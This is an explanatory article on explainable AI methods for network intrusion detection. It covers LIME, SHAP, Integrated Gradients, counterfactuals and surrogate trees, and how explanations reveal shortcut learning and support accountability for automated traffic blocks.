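# Explainable AI for Network Security and Accountability

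## What do networks decide automatically, and who needs the reasons?

Explainable artificial intelligence refers to methods that show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. In network security, the output is usually a judgement about traffic, such as whether a connection looks like an attack, which application it belongs to, or whether to let it through. A model learns its criteria from past examples, and people can't read those criteria directly from most of the models that researchers propose for networks. Operators want explanations so they can catch a model's mistakes, and auditors and customers want them so they can hold somebody to account when a decision does harm.

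Research on the subject has grown fast. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation methods in computer security, used Google Scholar to count 42 articles in 2015 and more than 2,600 in 2021. It is much less settled whether the explanations make network decisions easier to check or only make them seem easier to check. The answer depends a good deal on which decision is being checked and who is checking it.

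### From packets to a block

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches network traffic and raises an alert when it looks like an attack. Many learned detectors work on flows. A flow consists of the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, and software usually summarises it as a row of numbers called features, such as the connection's duration, its packet and byte counts, and the ports it used.

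CTU-13 is a public dataset that mixes ordinary traffic with traffic from machines infected with real malware. One harmless flow in it, from August 2011, lasted 8.96 seconds, contained 8 packets and 492 bytes, and went to port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web pages. Nadeem and colleagues gave the flow's twelve features to a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model labelled the flow malicious, an error called a false positive.

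The model first turns the features into a score, here the probability that the flow is malicious, and a threshold then turns the score into a label. Another harmless flow in the same experiment scored 65%. The same model would raise an alert for that flow with the threshold at 50%, but not at 80%. Any alert therefore depends partly on a threshold that somebody chose, which an explanation of the model alone leaves out.

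What happens after the decision depends on configuration. *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine* (Stultz, 2024) describes SnortML, a learned detector inside the Snort intrusion prevention system. Snort extracts the parameters of a web request and passes them to a neural network, which returns the probability that they contain an exploit. Depending on that probability, SnortML generates an alert, which an administrator can configure to block the traffic as well. According to Cisco's administrator guide, *SnortML*, the detector is on by default in the Maximum Detection policy, but under other policies someone has to set it to "Block" manually.

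People can intervene beforehand, when they set the threshold and choose between alerting and blocking, or afterwards, when an analyst reads the alert. The analyst typically works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and decides how to respond. How effective this second check is depends on the workload. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half are never investigated. Where the system only alerts, leaving an alert unopened has the same effect as deciding to let the traffic through.

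Most organisations still formally require a person to approve an AI tool's actions. In the survey behind Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions alone, while 70% require human approval. Darktrace sells such tools, so its figures call for some caution. Although 89% of respondents claim good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, 74% are limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until explainability improves. Respondents may believe they can see the reasoning but still be unwilling to rely on it.

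Networks automate other decisions besides intrusion alerts. In traffic classification, a model guesses which application produced a flow, so the network can put a video call ahead of a backup, for example. Access control admits or refuses a user, a device or a request. Cloudflare (2025), whose network relays traffic for many websites, describes a model that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program or a person sent it. The website's owner then writes a rule for which scores to turn away. Routing and radio scheduling decide which path traffic takes and which phone may transmit next. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models directly trigger attack mitigation, reconfiguration, access control and resource allocation in the next generation of mobile networks. Because it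 is a proposal, it is much weaker evidence of practice than a product manual.

The effects of mistakes also differ. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, and a wrong block cuts somebody off. A poor scheduling decision may slow a few hundred phones slightly, without giving their owners a specific incident to complain about.

### What learned models replaced

The older way to detect attacks, still widely used, is the signature, a hand-written rule that describes what a particular attack looks like in network traffic. According to Stultz, well-written signatures produce few or no false positives against known threats. But they lag behind new exploits, because somebody has to capture each exploit, analyze it, and write, test and release a rule. Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026) puts this delay at days or weeks, during which attackers can use the exploit.

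A learned model may recognise a new attack because it resembles old ones. In Stultz's demonstration, a small neural network trained on just two samples caught an altered version of an SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. The demonstration illustrates the idea but gives no detection rate. In its guide, Cisco does not promise that every attack will be detected or that updates will end.

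Operators gave up specific alert descriptions, as two examples show. Suricata's *Meta Keywords*, a page from the manual of an open-source NIDS, contains a sample signature that fires when a machine inside the network sends an HTTP GET request with the word "rule" in the address. The alert includes the message "HTTP GET Request Containing Rule in URI", a classification, a priority and the signature's number. A signature can also include a reference to a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for analysts who want to know why it matched. SnortML's first rule gives everything it catches the same description, "potential threat found in HTTP parameters via Neural Network Based Exploit Detection". The event details include the address that triggered the alert, so the analyst knows which request was flagged but has to work out what in it was suspicious.

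Signatures explain themselves because people can read the conditions that do the matching, not because each signature carries a message. In Suricata, the message has no effect on what the software inspects, so a mislabeled signature would still match the same traffic. Anyone who distrusts the message can compare the conditions with the request. A learned model can easily produce a message, but it lacks readable conditions to check that message against.

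*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) gives the black-box nature of learned models as the main reason practitioners hesitated to deploy them, even though the rules they already had were typically less effective. *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues) gives the same reason. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 responses, nonetheless found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Those tools include much besides intrusion detection, so the survey does not show that practitioners now accept the models discussed in the other two papers.

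### One blocked connection

Nadeem and colleagues complain that the literature uses words such as "transparent" and "accountable" interchangeably. The differences matter when something goes wrong. Suppose a bakery can't reach its card-payment service for an afternoon because its internet provider's model misclassified the traffic as an attack and blocked it.

Transparency means people can see how the provider reaches such decisions. Auditability means an independent person can later reconstruct this decision and check it against evidence. Accountability means an identifiable party must answer for the block and bear the consequences.

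The provider could have any one of these without the others. It might publish its model, a small decision tree, and the threshold, but keep no record of the traffic. The bakery could then read the whole tree without learning which branch its own flow had taken. Or the provider might run a neural network that its own engineers cannot read, but store the packets, the feature values, the threshold and the exact version of the model. An auditor could rerun the decision, get the same block, and see from the packets that they were ordinary card payments, so the decision would be auditable but still opaque. Or the provider might keep and publish nothing, under a contract that makes it compensate every customer it cuts off, for whatever reason. The bakery would then be compensated without learning why it was blocked. With a legible model and complete records, the bakery could get an explanation but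 no compensation if the provider, the model's vendor and the firm that staffs the SOC each disclaim liability in their contracts.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled the list of features for its bot model with duplicate rows. On the newer version of Cloudflare's software, the oversized list caused errors across much of its network. On the older version, every request received a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. If one of those visitors had asked for the reasons behind the score, analyzing how the model weighs its features would not have helped, because the fault was in the list of features.

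Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack but traced the cause within hours. The same day, the company published a timeline, the faulty query and an apology. It accepted responsibility, and most blocked users are told far less. But the published account was the company's own reconstruction, and outsiders would have needed the underlying records to audit the incident.

### Who asks, and what for

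Nadeem and colleagues sorted the people who use explanations in security into model users, model designers and adversaries. Their scheme fairly reflects the field in 2022. Of the studies they classified, 58% aimed to support users and 22.3% designers. The scheme leaves out auditors and groups end-users with analysts and operators as "model users". *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) offered an earlier, more general scheme of six roles around a machine-learning system, including "examiners", who audit or investigate it, and "decision-subjects", whom its decisions affect. Together, the two schemes give five parties with a legitimate interest in the reasons for a network's decisions.

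| Who | What they want to know | What they would do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model designer | Which features drive the output, and whether those features have anything to do with attacks | Remove misleading features and retrain the model |
| SOC analyst | Why this alert fired | Dismiss the alert or escalate it |
| Network operator | Whether the model is fit to act on | Move the threshold, choose between alert and block, or withdraw the model |
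| Outside auditor | Whether the evidence supports past decisions | Rerun decisions, report faults, demand changes |
| Affected customer | Why the block happened and how to lift it | Contest the decision, change a setting, claim compensation |

One explanation will rarely serve all five. The designer wants patterns across thousands of flows, whereas the analyst needs to understand one alert while others wait. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an auditor who reopens an old decision needs the explanation that the system gave, or would have given, at the time. That can be difficult when the model keeps changing, and Cloudflare refreshes its feature file every few minutes. Researchers often don't make clear whom their explanations are for. Nadeem and colleagues counted 17 studies that never specify an intended reader and six that treat the designer and the user as the same person.

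Explaining decisions is awkward in network security because an attacker whose traffic the network has blocked is also affected by a decision. If the provider tells the bakery which feature of its traffic led to the block, it has to expect a botnet's owner to ask for the same information.

### Explain the black box, or do without it?

There are two ways to supply reasons for a model's output. One is to compute a post-hoc explanation, using a separate method after the decision. The best-known such methods, LIME and SHAP, score each feature by how much it contributed to the result. The other way is to use an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, that is simple enough for people to read directly.

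*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. Rudin also denies that accuracy requires complexity, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful features. Network flow data seem to fit this description. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements.

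Jacobs and colleagues reply that replacing black boxes with simple models is "in general impractical" for networking, because the patterns that matter in network data are too intricate for people to design by hand. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but the CTU-13 experiment gives them some support. Nadeem and colleagues compared their gradient boosting machine with a nine-node decision tree, and at first the tree did nearly as well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on malicious and on benign flows) of 83.6% against 86.4%. But both models relied on the start time and the source port, which distinguished malicious from benign flows only because of how the researchers had collected the data. The tree had kept up largely because of these two features, which would be worthless on a live network. Without them, the larger model fell to 74.4% and the tree to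 58.1%, when guessing would score 50%.

That is one dataset and a very small tree, so it hardly rules out a better interpretable model. *Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) presents one that identified every previously unseen attack in the UKM-IDS20 dataset. The paper acknowledges that models that excel in laboratory tests often do poorly against modern attacks, and its own result comes from a benchmark dataset. Rudin's case against trusting post-hoc explanations still holds, but the claim that simple models are just as accurate looks weaker for network traffic. Nadeem and colleagues, who favour interpretable models where they are feasible, suggest using black boxes as a benchmark when searching for better interpretable models. Only 25.9% of the studies in their review used an interpretable model, and the majority applied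 post-hoc explanation.

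## How do explanation methods work on network traffic?

Post-hoc methods can give local or global explanations. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as the block on the bakery's card payments, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over many flows. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters across a whole dataset may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*).

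The methods also need different degrees of access to the model. Someone with black-box access can only submit flows and see the scores. White-box access adds the model's internal numbers, including its gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each feature changes. (Nadeem and colleagues instead use "white-box" for models simple enough to read. Someone with access to every number in a neural network may still not understand how it works.) *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists what the common methods require. LIME and the general form of SHAP need only scores, while Integrated Gradients needs gradients. An auditor who can only submit test flows can therefore use LIME and that form of SHAP, but not Integrated Gradients.

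### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME on a modest assumption. A model may behave in a very complicated way over all possible flows, but close to one particular flow a simple weighted sum of the features may imitate it well. To explain the score of one flow, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the flow, for example by adding random noise to the duration, the packet count and the other numbers.
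2. It runs each copy through the model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is large for copies close to the original flow and shrinks quickly with distance.
4. It fits a linear model to the copies and their scores, so that errors on heavily weighted copies cost more, and keeps only a few features.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on the SYN count, say, means that more SYN flags push the score up in the neighbourhood of this flow. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

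$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the flow, $z$ runs over the altered copies, and $f$ is the model being explained. $D$ measures the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood around the original. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features. In their version, $g$ takes a simplified input of on/off values, such as whether a word occurs in a text, because people may not understand the features that $f$ uses.

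The explanation depends on the chosen width, cap and way of altering the flow. LIME can at least measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that figure. If the score changes sharply even close to the flow, no linear model will fit well, and the figure should show the poor fit.

### SHAP

SHAP gives each feature a number for its share in a model's decision, called a feature attribution. It calculates these numbers using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

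Suppose an explanation method compares a flow with a reference flow. The first flow uses TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before sending data, and carries many SYN flags, which mark requests for a new TCP connection. A flood of such requests is a common attack. The reference flow uses UDP, a protocol without connection set-up, and carries no SYN flags. The model scores the reference flow at 0.10. Changing only the protocol to TCP raises the score to 0.40, adding only many SYN flags raises it to 0.20, and making both changes raises it to 0.90.

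How much TCP adds to the score depends on the order in which the features are added. If TCP comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, but if the SYN flags are already there, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90. The Shapley value is the average of TCP's contributions over the possible orders.

| Order | TCP adds | Many SYN flags add |
|---|---|---|
| TCP first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| SYN flags first | 0.70 | 0.10 |
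| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two attributions sum to 0.80, which equals the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. TCP alone adds 0.30, and the SYN flags alone add 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. An analyst who sees only "TCP 0.50, SYN flags 0.30" can't tell that half of the rise came from the combination.

With $M$ features the formula is

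$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that excludes feature $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, so the bracket is the amount feature $i$ adds to that set. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. It equals one half for both sets in the two-feature example.

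Lundberg and Lee argue that these are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the score. A feature that is absent gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or increases, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall. They show that LIME's usual settings break at least one of these rules. In the example, if LIME uses the same four scores and halves a copy's weight for each feature that differs from the real flow, the best linear fit assigns 0.57 to TCP and 0.37 to the SYN flags. This breaks the first rule, because the fit's estimate for the flow itself is about 0.86, while the model's score is 0.90.

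Computing Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The widely used intrusion dataset NSL-KDD has 41 features, which gives about 2.2 trillion sets for a single flow. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. SHAP software therefore estimates the values.

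The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this regression yield Shapley values:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

Very small and very large sets of features get the most weight because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or how removing it changes the prediction. The software replaces missing features with values from a collection of background flows, usually assuming that features vary independently. Faster versions use the internal structure of particular models. Deep SHAP works backwards through the layers of a neural network, and a later extension handles models built from decision trees.

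Filling in features one by one can produce traffic that no network would carry. In the example, the calculation included a score of 0.20 for a UDP flow with many SYN flags, which is impossible because SYN flags exist only in TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose resetting TCP-only fields to zero whenever the protocol isn't TCP. This turns the impossible flow back into the reference flow, which scores 0.10, and the attributions become 0.55 for TCP and 0.25 for the SYN flags. They still sum to 0.80, so checking the sum alone can't reveal that an impossible flow has affected the attributions.

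### Integrated Gradients

A neural network's gradient measures how much a small change in each feature moves the score, but it is an unreliable measure of the feature's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although it produced the entire score. Similarly, if a flow had far more SYN flags than the model needs to be certain, the SYN flag count would get no credit.

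Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to add up gradients along the way from a harmless starting point, called the baseline, to the actual flow:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's score, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real flow. In practice, the software divides the straight line from the baseline to the real flow into $m$ equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature from the baseline to the real flow. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

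As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, so users can check the arithmetic. Suppose the network in the SYN example computes $0.10+0.30a+0.10b+0.40ab$, which reproduces all four scores. Here $a$ goes from 0 for UDP to 1 for TCP, and $b$ goes from 0 for no SYN flags to 1 for many. With 20 steps, the method gives 0.51 for TCP and 0.31 for the SYN flags, which add up to 0.82 instead of 0.80. With more steps, the attributions converge to 0.50 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values.

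The two methods agree for this formula, but not for every formula. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is zero for both, and the input has values 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the feature with value 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature half, because neither can raise the score without the other. Both answers are defensible, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". They also argued that their method was the only one of its family to satisfy certain principles. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*,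 which proves uniqueness under other sets of principles.

The baseline is harder to choose for traffic than for pictures. A black image can serve as a blank, but a row of zeros describes a flow that lasted no time and contained nothing. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compare the zero row with another baseline, a real flow from the training data whose score is close to the decision threshold. Attributions measured against the zero row explain the whole difference between the flow and an empty record, while those measured against the borderline flow explain why the score crossed the threshold, which is probably closer to what an analyst wants to know.

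Protocols raise a further difficulty because a flow cannot be partway between UDP and TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' version interpolates only the continuous features, such as duration. It then switches the protocol and the other categorical features one at a time and attributes the resulting change in the score to each.

### Counterfactuals

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all attribute a model's score to its input features. A counterfactual instead describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a refused loan. The bank tells the applicant that their income was £30,000 and that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns what to change without having to understand the model.

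In the SYN example, suppose the network raises an alert at a score of 0.50 or more. The TCP flow would have scored 0.40 without the SYN flags, so the counterfactual explanation is "With no SYN flags, this flow would not have raised an alert." Unlike attributions, counterfactuals depend on the alert threshold. If the operator had set it at 0.30, the flow would still have raised an alert without the SYN flags.

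To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the model fixed and varies the input. It looks for a new input $x'$ whose score is close to a target $y'$ and which differs from the original $x$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes large changes. The software solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to penalize misses more heavily, and repeats until the score is close enough. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points because a search can get stuck in a local minimum. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

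The distance $d$ divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature normally varies. Without this scaling, a change of 500 bytes would count far more than a change of two packets, though it may be much more ordinary. The formula also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The MAD is zero for any feature that has the same value in more than half of the data, as rare flags in network traffic often do, so the software needs another scale for those features.

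Wachter and colleagues also had trouble with categorical features. They trained a small network to predict law students' grades from earlier marks, a test score and race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1. Their first search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. A search over flows needs to handle protocols the same way, and it also needs rules about which combinations of features can occur. Changing TCP to UDP while keeping the SYN flags lowers the example's score to 0.20, below the alert threshold, but no sender could make that change because UDP has no SYN flag.

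A counterfactual can also omit features that affected the decision. The one about SYN flags doesn't mention the protocol, which added more to the score than anything else. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule that out. A counterfactual could still be the most useful explanation for the bakery if it names something the bakery can change, but an auditor who wants to know everything the model relied on needs more than one.

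### Explaining the whole model

The simplest global explanation combines local ones. The software computes attributions for thousands of flows, then averages their sizes for each feature, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises some scores by 0.3 and lowers equally many by 0.3 would average to zero. El-Mahmoud and colleagues rank features this way over 5,000 flows. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) gives both local and global explanations of one detector, using LIME to explain individual decisions and a tool called ELI5 to list the ten features that matter most overall.

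A ranking doesn't show how the model combines its features. A surrogate tree attempts that by imitating the whole model with a decision tree that people can read:

1. Collect a large set of flows, with or without correct labels.
2. Run them through the complex model and record its outputs.
3. Train a small decision tree to predict those outputs from the same features.
4. On flows that the tree has not seen, count how often the tree and the model agree.

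The result of the last step is the tree's fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl(g(x_j)=f(x_j)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the number of test flows, $f$ the model and $g$ the tree, and the expression under the sum is 1 for each agreement and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so if the model misclassifies card payments as an attack, a good surrogate does too, and a reader can follow the branches that lead to the error. This makes surrogates useful for finding faults, and Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee on this idea.

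A decision tree can agree closely with a model without explaining its alerts. If the model calls 99% of flows harmless, a tree that calls every flow harmless has 99% fidelity but explains none of the alerts. Measuring fidelity separately on the flows that the model flagged would reveal this problem. A tree with thousands of branches may also copy the model closely but be no easier to read.

Building a surrogate tree requires only black-box access to the detector, so an outsider with enough flows and permission to submit them to it could build one. LIME also builds a surrogate, but a local one, using a linear model that imitates the detector only around a single flow.

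### Methods built for security data

The general explanation methods came from work on tables, text and images. Applying them to network data creates problems that security researchers have tried to fix one at a time.

Explaining models of network traffic is difficult partly because the features depend on each other. Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, applied SHAP to two neural networks trained on NSL-KDD. Three of the most influential features measure the rate of SYN errors, which are failed attempts to open a connection, over slightly different groups of connections. This is plausible, since floods of connection requests produce these errors. But the three rates tend to rise and fall together, so a method that varies one while holding the others fixed tests the model on traffic that rarely occurs.

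LEMNA, published in 2018, was an early attempt to handle dependent features. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, describe it as a relative of LIME designed for recurrent neural networks, which read their input as a sequence. LEMNA makes two changes. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of several, which can follow a boundary that bends. It also uses a technique called fused lasso, which penalises differences between the coefficients $\beta$ of neighbouring features:

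$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_j-\beta_{j-1}|$$

LEMNA pushes neighbouring features towards similar attributions. This makes sense for a sequence of bytes, because adjacent bytes often belong to one instruction. In a flow record, however, the neighbouring features may be duration and port number, and their order is an arbitrary result of the file format. Han and colleagues therefore mark LEMNA as unsuited to tabular data, the form most flow records take.

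DeepAID, Han and colleagues' own method, addresses detectors that have never seen an attack. Their main network example is Kitsune, which computes over 100 statistics for each packet and passes them to a group of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on normal traffic only, it reproduces normal traffic well and unusual traffic badly, so the detector uses the size of the error as its score:

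$$\text{error}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ statistics and $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's reproduction of it. An error above the threshold raises an alert. The detector needs no labelled attacks and may catch new ones. But methods such as LIME were designed for models trained to tell labelled classes apart, and this detector has learned only what normal traffic looks like.

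DeepAID therefore explains an anomaly by finding a reference, an input that the detector would accept as normal, and reporting the few differences that matter most. This is similar to searching for a counterfactual with "normal" as the target. For example, an analyst might learn that the detector would have accepted a packet as normal if its sender's traffic rate had been different. Han and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones on quality and speed in tests on three detectors, one each for network packets, system logs and login records. They designed both the method and the tests, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. They also add a component called Distiller, which stores explanations and experts' corrections in a simple model that operators can edit.

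A third problem is that some detectors take past traffic into account. They do this because each connection in a port scan may look harmless, and only the series reveals the scan. If an explanation method alters only the latest packet, it can't show that earlier packets caused the alert. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for such detectors. It alters past inputs as well as the current one, so that earlier packets can receive a share of the attribution. This raises the question of how far back the explanation should go, which doesn't arise for a classifier of single images.

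xNIDS also models dependencies among features. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues question both the assumption that features are independent and LEMNA's assumption that adjacent features contribute alike, since neither fits structured network data. They went to this trouble because they wanted explanations precise enough to generate blocking rules, where crediting the wrong packet could mean blocking the wrong machine.

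Even a correct list of features may not mean much to the person reading it. An attribution such as "dst_host_srv_serror_rate: 0.21" uses the dataset's terms, while an analyst thinks in terms of scans, floods and stolen passwords. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, present EXP-SEC, a framework that aims to explain alerts in line with analysts' knowledge of the field. DeepAID and xNIDS concentrate on what the detector computed, and an explanation in analysts' terms would still have to accurately reflect that computation.

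### Which methods can keep up with live traffic?

Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes for a large image network. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give more recent figures for intrusion detectors, averaged over four public datasets. Their protocol-aware versions include steps such as repairing impossible flows and choosing a borderline baseline.

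| Method | What it explains | Access it needs | Standard version, per explanation | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One flow | Scores | 92–127 ms | 1,691–1,738 ms |
| SHAP | One flow | Scores; faster versions use the model's structure | 0.1–65 ms | 249–1,991 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | One flow | Gradients | 0.7 ms | 55 ms |
| DeepLIFT | One flow | Activations inside the network | 0.01 ms | 6.7 ms |
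| Counterfactual | One flow | Scores, and gradients for a fast search | – | – |
| Surrogate tree | Whole model | Scores | – | – |

DeepLIFT, the fastest, compares a neural network's internal activity for the real flow with that for a reference flow. It passes the differences back to the input features in a single sweep, whereas Integrated Gradients needs many steps. SHAP's running time depends heavily on the model. It took 65 ms for a neural network but 0.1 ms for XGBoost, a gradient boosting machine like the one in the CTU-13 experiment.

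Whether these methods are fast enough depends on how much the operator wants explained. They are fast enough if the operator wants only alerts explained. For the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs reports, standard LIME at its slowest would need just over six minutes of computing, and the slowest protocol-aware method would need under two hours. An analyst who opens one alert would wait at most two seconds.

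Explaining every flow as it passes is far more demanding. On a link with 10,000 new flows a second, LIME at 127 ms per flow would need about 1,270 parallel processes. Integrated Gradients would need seven. One would be enough for DeepLIFT and only just enough for SHAP on XGBoost. The protocol-aware versions would be infeasible at this rate, except perhaps DeepLIFT, which would need 67 processes. These are rough estimates, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not state their hardware and used stored datasets instead of live traffic. However, the methods differ so much in speed that a faster machine would not change their order. Han and colleagues rate LIME and LEMNA as inefficient, and DeepLIFT and DeepAID as at least partly efficient, which is consistent with this order.

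Counterfactual searches are probably among the slower methods, since each explanation requires a new optimisation from several starting points. A surrogate tree takes time to train, but reading off a flow's branch afterwards takes almost none. However, the tree needs replacing whenever the operator retrains the model.

Averages also don't show the bursts of alerts when speed matters most. An attack can set off 10,000 alerts in a minute, which a single LIME process would take about 21 minutes to explain. An operator could explain only a sample of the alerts or switch to a faster method that needs white-box access, but that access may not be available if the detector's vendor supplies only scores.

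## Can explanations show that a network model learned the wrong thing?

A model can score well in tests without having learned anything about attacks. This happens when it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. Researchers usually test a model on a held-out part of the same dataset, where the shortcut works just as well, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. An explanation might reveal it by showing which features the model's decisions depend on, so that someone who knows networks can judge whether those features make sense.

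Nadeem and colleagues used their CTU-13 botnet detector to show model designers how this works. They explained 140 of its decisions, 100 correct and 40 wrong, and noticed that it relied on the start time and the source port. To check the start time, they took the harmless flow that had scored 65% and moved it four weeks earlier, changing nothing else. The model then classified it as benign with a probability of 94%, because it had learned when the infected machines were running. The operating system normally picks the source port arbitrarily, but the infected machines in CTU-13 used only a small set of ports.

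Explanations of single mistakes were harder to use. They helped the researchers decide where to look, but finding the cause also required the training data. For the false positive that lasted 8.96 seconds, SHAP gave the most weight to the connection's state and the number of bytes from the source. The researchers understood the error only after they searched the training data and found that those values occurred almost exclusively in malicious flows. In another case, the detector missed an attack on port 3389, which remote desktop software uses and attackers often target. The model had treated the port as a sign that traffic was harmless, because most of the machines that used remote desktop in CTU-13 were harmless.

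### How Trustee builds its tree

Jacobs and colleagues wanted to inspect a whole model instead of one flow at a time. Their tool, Trustee, builds a surrogate tree, preferably from the data used to train the model. It works as follows, with the settings they suggest as a starting point:

1. Run the dataset through the model and record its outputs as the labels to imitate.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data, split it in two, and train a tree on one part.
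3. Find the samples in the other part where the tree and the model disagree. Add them to the dataset again with the model's outputs, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the 10 branches that classify the most samples.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, and output the pruned tree that agrees most with the other nine.

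For classifiers, Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score instead of a simple count of agreements. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of samples given a label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of samples deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here the model's own outputs serve as the correct answers. Elsewhere in this section, F1 measures a detector against the true labels.

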